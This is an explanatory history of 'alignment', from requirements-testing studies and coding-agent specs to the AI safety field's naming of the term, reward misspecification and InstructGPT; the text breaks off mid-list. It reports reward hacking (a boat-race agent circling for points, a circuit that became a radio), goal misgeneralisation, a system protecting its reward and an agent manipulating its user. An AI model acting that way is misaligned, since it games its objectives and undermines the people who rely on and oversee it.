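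## Software engineering, 2000s to today: matching requirements, tests and teams

After a company has fitted its technology plans to its business strategy, someone has to work out what each program should do and check that the program does it. On large projects, different people usually do these two jobs, often in different departments. Software engineers use "alignment" to describe how well the two groups and their documents fit together. By 2026, these methods had spread to AI. Developers were writing specifications for coding agents, and some researchers were treating AI alignment as a requirements problem.

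### Requirements and two ways of checking them

*The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) defines a system's requirements as the human objectives it exists to satisfy. Requirements engineers find out what those objectives are, write them down, settle conflicts between them, and update the record when people change their minds.

A requirement concerns the world, while a specification concerns only the machine. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew this distinction, and Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express it in a formula:

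*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever *D* and *S* hold, *R* holds too. Suppose an online shop requires that no goods stay reserved for more than 30 days without payment (*R*). The specification is that the program cancels any order still unpaid after 30 days (*S*). This satisfies *R* only if warehouse staff put the goods back on sale when an order is cancelled (*D*). If they ignore cancellations, the program can meet its specification while the goods stay reserved, and *R* fails.

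Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is what the customer needs. A tester can verify the shop's program by creating an unpaid order, moving the program's clock forward a month and checking that the program cancels the order. The warehouse manager might validate the program by using it for a few weeks and seeing whether the shelves clear.

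### Tracing a requirement back to strategy

Strategic alignment reached software engineering late. In *B-SCP*, Bleistein, Cox and colleagues (2005) complained that requirements researchers had "all but ignored" business strategy. Their framework, named after business strategy, context and process, combines three kinds of diagram that analysts already used separately.

A goal model represents the strategy. Its top level contains aims that nobody can measure directly, the middle contains measurable goals, and the bottom contains tasks. A context diagram shows the people, organisations and devices around the machine and what passes between them. A role activity diagram shows who does what, and in what order.

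The online shop's strategy might be to have more in stock than its rivals. A measurable goal supporting that strategy could be to send 95% of orders the next day, and one task could be to cancel unpaid orders. The context diagram would include the warehouse staff, and the role activity diagram would show them returning goods to the shelves. B-SCP requires the roles in the role activity diagram to match the entities in the context diagram, and links each process to a goal. An analyst can therefore start from a small technical requirement and find out what it is for, or start from the strategy and look for goals that no process serves.

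Bleistein and colleagues applied B-SCP to the case of Seven-Eleven Japan and concluded that the method was feasible, but one example could not show that companies using it end up with better systems. B-SCP also takes the stated strategy as its standard, whereas in the Strategic Alignment Model new technology can change the strategy. At a company like Charles Schwab, where each division pursued its own projects, an analyst could draw a flawless goal model for every division and the company could still end up with overlapping systems.

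The approach does not depend much on software. *Modelling the alignment of information systems* describes its use on a sustainable procurement policy that mostly involved new rules and clerical work.

### Thirty interviews in six companies

Tracing a requirement up to the strategy does not ensure that anyone tests it. The most detailed study of the link between requirements and tests is *Challenges and Practices in Aligning Requirements with Verification and Validation* (2014), by Bjarnason, Runeson and colleagues. It draws on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 30 practitioners from six companies, held over a year from May 2009. The companies employed between 50 and 1,000 software developers, in fields including rail traffic, cars and telecoms.

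The researchers took their definition of "align" from the Macmillan dictionary: "activities or systems organised so that they match or fit well together". They compared requirements work and testing to bookends that hold up the development work between them.

Earlier research had often concentrated on traceability, meaning recorded links between documents, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that have no test, or tests to revise after a change. Bjarnason and colleagues use "alignment" to cover both these links and the links between people's roles and activities. For example, it matters whether testers see the requirements before they are final and whether the two departments want the same thing.

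A company can have trace links between requirements and tests without alignment, and vice versa. The rail and car companies kept full trace links because their products were safety-critical, yet they still had trouble communicating changes. The consultancy kept no such links, and one of its developers said it had matched requirements to tests because its process was "more of a discussion". Relying on discussion is easier for a consultancy whose projects mostly involved four to ten people.

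The study identified ten main challenges and 27 practices that the companies used or suggested:

| Challenge | Example from the interviews | A practice that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing goals | Business and development units worked to different targets | Involve customers and developers in writing requirements |
| Cooperating | Developers rejected requirements late because they had never approved them | Have different roles review requirements together |
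| Writing good requirements | Testers had to guess what was missing | Have testers review the requirements |
| Testing well | A company could run 100,000 tests, but only 9% were relevant | Let customers define acceptance tests |
| Keeping up with changes | Testers learned of deleted requirements from the updated specification | Include testers in decisions about changes |
| Matching levels of detail | The team delivered every requirement but missed the original intention | Talk to the customer throughout the project |
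| Tracing | Engineers who could not find a requirement started guessing | Make someone responsible for the links |
| Finding time and staff | People wrote requirements without considering the cost of testing them | Have testers explain what a change will cost |
| Managing documents | One company had about 50,000 requirements in its database | Use tools suited to the project's size |
| Outsourcing | Contracts came too early to trace suppliers' specifications properly | Train the outside testers |

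Bjarnason and colleagues concluded that cooperation and communication are central to alignment. One requirements engineer's advice was to "start talking to each other!" They also found that tests can only be as good as the requirements they are based on, that large companies need different methods from small ones, and that companies keep the most thorough records when customers or regulators require it.

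The interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of what works. Half the interviewees came from one company, and the researchers declined to rank the challenges or practices because the open-ended interviews did not all cover the same topics. Nobody measured whether teams that talked more delivered fewer defects. A workshop in August 2014 offered some support for the findings. According to its summary by Felderer, Bjarnason and colleagues (2014), in *1st International Workshop on Requirements and Testing (RET '14)*, one speaker had found most of the same challenges in the public sector, and participants again stressed communication. But Bjarnason helped to organise the workshop, so this support is not fully independent.

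More alignment is not always better. Interviewees at the rail and car companies wanted testers to work separately from developers so that the testers would not adopt the developers' interpretation of a requirement. But Bjarnason and colleagues noted that separate testers hear less about what the requirements mean.

When software at one of the telecoms companies missed a required quality level, the company often changed the requirement to match what the software already did. This made the documents agree with the product but did not help the customer.

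In software engineering, "alignment" can also mean how similarly different teams work. Wohlrab, Knauss and Pelliccione (2019) use it this way in *Why and How to Balance Alignment and Diversity of Requirements Engineering Practices*, a study of the car industry. They recommend letting teams work in their own ways early in development, then enforcing more uniformity as a release approaches. Two teams that use the same template can be aligned in this sense even if neither communicates with its testers.

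### A change that testers miss, and a mistake that everyone shares

In the online shop, a requirement could change without the testers' knowledge like this:

1. The requirements document states that the program cancels unpaid orders after 30 days. The matching test creates an unpaid order, expects it to be open on day 29, and expects a cancellation by day 31.
2. The warehouse runs short of space. The product manager and the lead developer agree to cut the limit to 14 days, but neither updates the document or tells the testers.
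3. The lead developer changes the program and goes on holiday.
4. A tester runs the old test. The program has already cancelled the order by day 29, so the test fails and the tester reports a defect.
5. Another developer checks the document, finds "30 days", and changes the program back.
6. The test passes, and the shop releases the program with the old behaviour.

Everyone after step 2 acted sensibly given what they knew, and the program did what the last developer programmed it to do. The harm came from missing information, so this is a coordination failure. A two-line email to the testers and developers would have prevented it.

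Now suppose that everyone hears about the new limit. The document, the program and the test all use 14 days, and every test passes. But many of the shop's business customers pay all their bills at the end of the month, so the program starts cancelling orders from some of the shop's best customers. Nobody at the shop had looked into how business customers pay, so there was no disagreement or withheld information to uncover. More meetings between developers and testers would only have made them more confident in the wrong number. The shop wanted to free its shelves without losing good sales, but the instruction it gave the program lost some of those sales. This is a specification failure, the ordinary-software equivalent of giving an AI system the wrong goal.

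Companies address the first of these failures with change management. At one of the telecoms companies, an interviewee described a developer, a tester, a project manager and a requirements engineer sitting down together whenever a requirement changed. Trace links then help them find the tests that need revising. Companies address the second failure with validation, showing customers prototypes or letting them try early versions. This has to happen early. Customers of the same telecoms company did not test one product thoroughly until a few weeks before launch, when it was too late to act on their suggestions.

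The procedures overlap a little, since a warehouse manager who tried the program would notice full shelves whatever the cause. A failure can also have more than one cause. If a clerk in the accounts department knew when business customers pay and nobody asked, sharing information would have prevented the second failure as well.

Some interviewees made the same distinction. A systems architect at the car company said that its current problem was requirements that were not always correct and complete, rather than the alignment of requirements with testing. Another described, from a customer's point of view, a product that had no bug but made it hard to do what the customer had originally intended.

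### Specifications for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, changes and tests programs from instructions in ordinary language. If a developer gives those instructions only in a chat, colleagues cannot review them and the next agent cannot read them. Many developers therefore write them down in a specification, or "spec", for the agent to follow. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the usual order, with the specification as the source of truth and the code as a secondary product.

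*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Developers first added 92% of the files in 2026. The researchers also examined 266 active and popular projects more closely and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

Most of the toolmakers thought a spec should describe what to build, not how to build it. In the 266 projects, however, an estimated 77.6% of specs included implementation details, such as file and function names. These details can help an agent, but they also go out of date sooner. About 81.5% of the spec files had only one recorded version, partly because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, creates a new file for each change and archives the old ones. A single version therefore doesn't necessarily mean that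 a spec was neglected.

Few people seem to be involved in most specs. Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specs. In the few organisations where specs passed between developers and other staff, some interviewees reported better shared understanding. One product owner told a developer, "Now I see what my developers are doing". A developer who worked alone said specs had improved collaboration with the coding agents but not with other people.

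Most interviewees also thought specs made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the AI models. One team on Reddit had used specs for months and could not prove that the code was any better.

Checking is a bigger concern, since nearly all the interviewees relied mainly on tests that agents had written. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) warn in *The Specification Paradox* that a single reading of an ambiguous requirement can spread through the code, the tests and the documentation. Suppose the shop's spec gives customers "14 days" to pay and the shop means working days. An agent that assumes calendar days will write a program that cancels too early and a test that expects it to, so the test will pass. A separate tester who had assumed working days would have seen a test fail and asked about it. The rail company keeps testers apart from developers for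 this reason, which is also a good reason to have someone else, or at least a different AI model, write the tests without seeing the code.

Sirqueira and Faciroli go further and argue that AI depends more on good specifications written by people as it gets better at writing software. Their evidence is thin. They cite an experiment on regulatory text in which extra context raised GPT-4's accuracy from 41% to 81%, and GPT-3.5's from 30% to 63%. The stronger model gained more percentage points (40 against 33), but its accuracy grew by a smaller factor (1.98 against 2.1). The experiment shows that context helped these two models, both long out of date, but it doesn't show that better models need context more.

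They also say that AI systems do not negotiate requirements or work out an organisation's unstated aims. Agarwal and colleagues heard more encouraging accounts, in which agents asked questions while drafting specs and some developers discovered from the drafts what they had not yet decided. An agent that asks "working days or calendar days?" has done part of a requirements engineer's job, but it still may not know which people disagree about the answer.

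### When a system learns its behaviour from data

A coding agent produces an ordinary program, which engineers can test and trace in the usual ways. An AI model is harder to handle because nobody writes its behaviour down. Bennaceur and colleagues propose treating its alignment as the relation *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*, where *S* includes the training data, the learned model and the program around it. Their method is to search for realistic situations in which the system breaks a requirement, work out which assumption failed, and repair it.

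They tried this on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. In an early experiment, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, though it detected adults more reliably. The requirement to avoid pedestrians was right and the brake controller worked as designed, but children appear smaller in the camera image and the training data had not prepared the detector for them. The researchers compared several repairs:

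| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Trained the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Trained it further on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and in fog remained |
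| Made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Stated limits on visibility, detection speed and confidence | The guarantees became clearer |

The results are a good reason to consider more than one kind of repair, but the experiment was small and was run entirely in simulation. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so this explanation looks doubtful and something else probably contributed.

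The last row of the table needs the most care because if engineers declare that the car is not meant for thick fog, failures in thick fog no longer count against it. That is honest if the car then refuses to drive in those conditions. Otherwise, it is similar to what the telecoms company did when it changed its requirements to match its software.

The formula also describes goal misgeneralisation well. In the coin-collecting video game, the system met its requirement only when the coin was at the end of the level, an assumption about the surroundings (*D*) that nobody had written down. Requirements engineers have long looked for such assumptions, and this skill carries over well to AI.

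Traceability carries over less well. An engineer can point to the line in the shop's program that contains the 14-day limit, but no line in the detector corresponds to "recognise children". Changing a requirement is also harder, because somebody has to retrain the model or alter the program around it, even if everyone hears about the change. A repair can also cause problems elsewhere. When the researchers adjusted the detector to miss fewer children, the car braked more often when it didn't need to.

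A passed test also reveals less about a learned system, because it may do well only on the kinds of case its developers thought of. As a precaution, machine learning developers normally keep some examples out of training and test the system on them afterwards. To address this problem, *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes doing the same with whole requirements.

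In this framework, each requirement consists of a way to score errors, a set of situations and a maximum acceptable error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. A single average score could hide bad driving in the hazards because they are rare. With separate limits, better driving on ordinary roads cannot make up for collisions in hazards. The aim is to minimise the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole family of requirements, including ones it never saw in training.

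They also prove how much testing is enough. For each requirement, the penalty is the square of the amount by which the system's error exceeds the acceptable level. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average penalty over the whole family of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. With errors on a scale from 0 to 1, their simplest method needs 8 ln(4/*δ*)/*ε*² fresh requirements and 1/*ε* examples of each, both rounded up, to estimate the gap to within *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, that means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, or 35,060 examples. The method also needs 35,060 examples from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120.

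That is a lot of requirements. The rail company in the 2014 study typically had 600 to 800 at system level for an entire project. The precision is also modest, since a system that exceeded every limit by 0.3 would have an average penalty of only 0.09. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem guarantees that this number is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Developers could also have an AI model write thousands of requirements, but these would reflect the model's understanding of what people want.

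A larger problem is that all the requirements could be wrong. If the shop wrote thousands of requirements assuming that every honest customer pays within 14 days, the ones it held back would contain the same error as the ones it used, and the system could pass them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is still an open problem. They have extended verification to requirements the system has not seen, but someone still has to validate the requirements.

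For the shop, that someone could be a customer or the warehouse manager. An AI system that millions of people use has no single customer who can approve its requirements. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers often used "value alignment" imprecisely or without defining it. It defines the term as an ongoing process between people and AI systems that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Requirements engineers also balance such demands, but they can usually ask whoever is paying for the software to make the final decision.

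## 2014 to 2018: AI safety researchers adopt the word

An online shop that writes the wrong time limit into its specification loses some customers and then changes the number. Since at least 1960, people have worried about machines too fast or too capable to correct this way. For most of that time, nobody called this an alignment problem. The word caught on within a few weeks at the end of 2014, and accounts of who chose it conflict.

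### The purpose put into the machine

Many people in the 1950s assumed that machines would always stay under control because only what someone had put into a machine could come out of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) disagreed and gave the example of a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

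Wiener worried most about speed. The owner of an automated bottle factory, set to produce as much as possible, might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win by the games' scoring while the country was destroyed. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

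Just before that warning, Wiener made a more general point that sounds like a description of a coordination failure. He expected disasters wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate incompletely about it. The sales department and warehouse that pick incompatible standards would fit this description. The bottle factory fits it less well, because only the owner has preferences to communicate. The owner needed a better instruction or a chance to stop the machine in time, so this is a value-specification failure, even though Wiener introduced it in terms of cooperation.

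*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the problem. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first hoped to build a safe advanced AI itself. He called such a system "Friendly AI", meaning one whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. He later proposed that it should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wanted to be.

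Burden et al. note that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement this would take. Friendly AI was therefore a social problem as well as a technical one, because engineers might learn to give an AI any goal they liked and still find that people's wishes conflicted, however well informed those wishes were.

The forum post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* complained that people switched between a broad and a narrow meaning of the term. It raised the concern that they could do this instead of arguing for the particular approach that the narrow meaning described.

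### Two months in 2014

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known as the Singularity Institute until 2012, were drafting a research agenda in the autumn of 2014. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

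In the same weeks, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used the word in public. On 14 November the online magazine Edge published Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which argued that fear of intelligent machines was close to a religious belief. Russell's reply appeared later that month, and the Cambridge research centre CSER reported it on 8 December in a notice, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

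Russell argued that the danger lay in machines that are good at making decisions but have the wrong objective. A system that optimises an objective covering only some variables will often push the others to extremes. Wiener's factory does this with its stock, because its objective counts only output. Russell therefore thought AI researchers should aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and said they would need to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems.

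On 23 December 2014, MIRI announced its finished agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building a system that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the system cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

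To show why reliability needed separate work, they described an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The design passed its test but would presumably have failed in a room without other computers.

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a system's makers to have a theoretical understanding of why they could trust it, even if it seemed aligned. In a later MIRI agenda for machine-learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016) distinguished between specifying the right values and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Wiener had likewise been concerned with both getting the purpose right and being able to intervene if it was wrong.

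All three challenges concern the relationship between programmers and their machine, not whether the programmers agree with one another, or with anyone else, about which goals are beneficial.

### Who suggested it

The accounts of the word's origin come mostly from forum comments written years later:

| Source | Account | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger | Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly | His own memory |
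| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Russell coined "value alignment problem" for the main part of a larger problem | A reference page he wrote |
| A forum user who co-hosted an event with Russell | Russell said he did not coin the name of the problem | A report of a conversation |
| Another forum user | Bensinger picked up the phrase from Russell's November essay, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 | A reconstruction from published texts |

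Bensinger and Russell could both be right, because suggesting a word is different from coining it. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already used the phrase "value alignment" in a 2002 AI conference paper. If Russell had come across it there or elsewhere, he could have recommended it to MIRI and later truthfully denied inventing it. But few people cited the 2002 paper, and nobody has shown that Russell read it. He may also have thought the question was about "AI alignment", a name he has never used consistently. He later preferred "provably beneficial AI" and then "the problem of control".

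Russell's reply cannot have appeared before 14 November, and MIRI's drafts had changed by 20 November. MIRI could have taken the word from the published reply only if the reply came out in those six days and MIRI's staff adopted the word almost at once. This makes Bensinger's account of a private suggestion somewhat more plausible, although MIRI's earlier drafts show that its staff were already using "aligned" as an ordinary adjective. The documents do not establish who first suggested the word to whom, but they show that Russell was using "value alignment problem" in public by the end of November 2014 and that MIRI was calling its whole subject alignment by 23 December.

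Outsiders soon credited Russell with the name. The Duck of Minerva blog post *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) attributed it to him without mentioning MIRI. But the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, so ideas had also passed from Yudkowsky to Russell.

No document or recollection shows that Russell or MIRI borrowed the word from management or sociology. Mark Liberman found no link to the sociologists, and neither Russell's 2014 reply nor the recollections mention strategic alignment.

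The evidence for a connection with economics is better. In another piece for Edge, Russell suggested that a household robot could learn what people value by watching them make coffee, and compared this with methods economists use to infer preferences from behaviour. Bensinger later connected "AI alignment" with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "second principal-agent problem", between developers and the AI they build. That problem resembles the one Jensen and Meckling described, but the connection doesn't show that the word came from economists. By 2014, educated people had been talking about aligned interests for decades and could use the word without taking it from anyone in particular.

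### The names they turned down

Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, a reference page he revised until January 2017, explained the word by comparing AI to a rocket, which you still have to point in a particular direction after you build it. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He also thought "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an addition to the real work. He wrote that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for.

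The change from "control" to "alignment" also affected which solutions the name covered. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" between 2016 and 2018, pointed out that the control problem is about coping with an AI that may want something different from its operator. Locking the AI in a very secure box could solve that problem, but it doesn't count as alignment, which means avoiding the difference.

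"Value alignment" was the closest alternative, and Yudkowsky's page at first used "value alignment theory" as a name for the whole field. Bensinger gave two reasons for dropping "value". MIRI did not want people to think that teaching an AI what to value was the whole problem, because its agenda treated this as only one part. He also thought the phrase could suggest that people and AI systems each have values, and that the task is to bring the two sets together.

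Under that second reading, alignment becomes a coordination problem instead of a specification problem. If sales and the warehouse disagree about which standard to use, either can reasonably give way. If alignment between a person and an AI worked like that, the person could give way instead of the AI, and a chatbot that talked its users into liking its answers would count as aligned.

A rocket has no preferred destination, so Yudkowsky's image avoids this misunderstanding. But in his image, someone has already chosen the destination. The people who build a rocket can disagree about where it should go, and better steering won't resolve that disagreement.

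MIRI's choice of name did not immediately replace the other names. In 2016 Russell received more than $5.5 million for a research centre in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* listed the study of value alignment among the centre's main objectives. "AI alignment" spread further in 2018, when a newsletter adopted it in April and an online forum for researchers in July. By then, people were already using the term in both broader and narrower senses.

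### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, compared an AI system's goal with an employment contract. It began with the ideal contract between a principal and an agent. This contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every possible situation, and someone would enforce it. The agent could then do well only by doing what the principal wanted.

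Real contracts leave out much of what could happen. One of the paper's examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A reward function, the rule that gives an AI system points during training, has similar gaps. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race, but it went round in circles hitting the targets that earned points.

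Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched economists' explanations for the gaps in contracts with explanations for the gaps in rewards:

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designers did not foresee a side effect |
| Working out and writing every term would cost too much | Designing a fuller reward would cost too much |
| A court could not observe or verify what happened | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the distinction |
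| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a judge to settle disputes | The designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| One party hides information or prefers a vague term | The designers withhold information from the system to improve its learning, or an advanced system tries to protect its current reward |

The last row is the loosest match, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. Even so, the table supports the paper's main conclusion that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If that is right, the owner of the support system that earned points for closing tickets could have been more careful, but still couldn't have written a perfect rule.

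Designers can still choose which imperfect rule to use. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, it can be best to reward the measurable task less. They gave the example of a teacher on a fixed salary, who has less reason to neglect creative problem-solving than one who earns a bonus for test scores.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, whose courtesy is harder to reward than its speed. Suppose cutting in front of other cars saves 2 minutes, but the designers think the rudeness is as bad as losing 3 minutes. They give the car 1 point for each minute saved and take away 3 points for cutting in, but their system detects only one case in five. Cutting in then earns an average of 2 − 3/5 = 1.4 points, so the car learns to do it. If the designers reduce the reward to a quarter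 of a point per minute, cutting in earns an average of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points, so the car learns not to do it.

The lesson applies only partly to AI systems, because designers can't give them the equivalent of a fixed salary. A teacher whose pay never changes may still teach well out of pride or affection for the children, but an AI system that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from.

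Another suggestion came from research on property rights. When a principal can't write a good contract, the best solution may be to sell the agent the whole business, because an owner bears all the consequences. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also reflects advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought this might have discouraged Google's system from labelling black people as gorillas. Perhaps it would have, because the insult was also bad for business, but such a reward would do little to discourage harms that didn't hurt the company.

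The most important argument in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) concerns situations that a contract doesn't cover. The paper takes an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot earns points for moving boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase, whereas a person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round it.

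The person's written contract is as incomplete as the robot's reward, but laws and customs fill the gaps. The person knows that the employer could make them pay for the vase, dismiss them or tell others not to hire them, and they might also feel ashamed. Lawyers call the unwritten obligations "implied terms". People can work out most of these terms for themselves, and a court can decide the difficult cases.

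A list of these obligations would not be enough for the robot, since it would be as incomplete as any other contract. A general rule against disturbing things would also fail, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently. But the vase might be sacred to those people, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that an AI system would have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to count predicted condemnation against an action.

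Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each box it moves, and can move 30 boxes in an hour by going straight through the vase or 25 by going round it. If it breaks the vase, it loses 20 points multiplied by the probability that the community would condemn the breakage. On an ordinary day it estimates that probability at 90%, so it would lose 18 points and gain only 5 by breaking the vase, and it goes round. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, it might estimate the probability at 10%. It would then lose only 2 points and still gain 5, so it goes straight through.

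But the designer has to choose the 20 points. If they chose 5, the robot would break the vase in both cases, since it would lose only 4.5 points even on an ordinary day. Adding the community's judgement to the reward narrows the gap, but the result still depends on the designer's judgement.

The comparison with employment has other limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged. An employee has their own interests, while an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer gives it. They argued that this difference shrinks once training starts, because a system whose stated reward differs from what people want will pursue the reward at people's expense, much as a self-interested employee would. They also conceded that fines and lost business are hard to apply to a machine. They had more hope for an equivalent of shame, in which the system penalises itself for actions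 it expects people to condemn.

They were less clear about failures in learning. An employee can read a contract and know what it rewards, so a complete contract would solve the employer's problem with a rational employee. But an AI system learns only from the situations it meets in training, so even a complete reward function would not rule out goal misgeneralisation. The system in the coin-collecting game went wrong even though its reward was correct.

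The comparison also leaves open who the principal is. A contract names its parties, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI to serve designers, users and everyone else its behaviour affects. They also counted combining these people's preferences as an alignment problem, so they used the word for disagreements between people as well as badly written rewards. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, later used the principal-agent framework to argue that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it.

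## 2018 to 2026: the word widens inside AI research

By 2018 "AI alignment" was the name of a research field, but researchers had not agreed on what would make a system aligned. Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition that year. Over the next eight years the word spread to commercial chatbots, academic conferences and reports of AI agents misbehaving, and it meant something slightly different in each.

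### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries hard to help but sometimes misunderstands an instruction.

In Christiano's fruit example, suppose Rosa has an AI agent that buys her groceries. The agent buys apples because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano would call this agent aligned because it was trying to buy what she wanted. A different agent knows that she prefers oranges but buys apples anyway, because it has learned to keep the bill low whatever she wants. That agent is misaligned. Rosa gets apples either way, so she can't tell from the shopping which agent she has. But telling the agent that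 she prefers oranges would solve the problem only in the first case.

Christiano wanted to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from that of working out what the right thing is. He thought the first problem was more urgent and probably needed different techniques. An agent trying to help Rosa would also try to find out what she liked, and would ask her when the answer mattered enough to justify interrupting her.

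Paul Christiano admitted that his definition of alignment was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and researchers can't assume that it is trying to do what they trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define.

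Other researchers objected that the word already had a broader meaning. Yudkowsky had used it on his reference page for the whole subject of building advanced AI that produces good outcomes. One critic complained that Christiano's definition excluded some crucial problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Under that definition, Rosa's agent would still be aligned if, while sincerely trying to help her, it persuaded her with a brilliant but mistaken argument to eat nothing but oranges.

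Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which research mattered most. But he thought the broad definition was worse, because it would cover almost any useful work on AI. Better predictions usually lead to better outcomes, so even research on prediction would count as alignment.

Both sides could cite precedents. MIRI's 2014 definition, which was about the goals a system pursues, is close to Christiano's, while Yudkowsky's page supported Christiano's critics. Christiano eventually adopted a more specific name, "intent alignment", which he used when he was asked on the podcast AXRP (2021) what alignment was.

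### Training a chatbot to follow instructions

Rosa's agent is imaginary, but by 2020 OpenAI had a real system, GPT-3, that could do many things and rarely did them when asked. It was a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on the internet. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post on the word's history, gives an example. If a user typed a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then added "apple", GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". It could translate, but the user had to write the request as a text to complete.

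Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wanted models to act in accordance with users' intentions. In practice, they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
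2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers.
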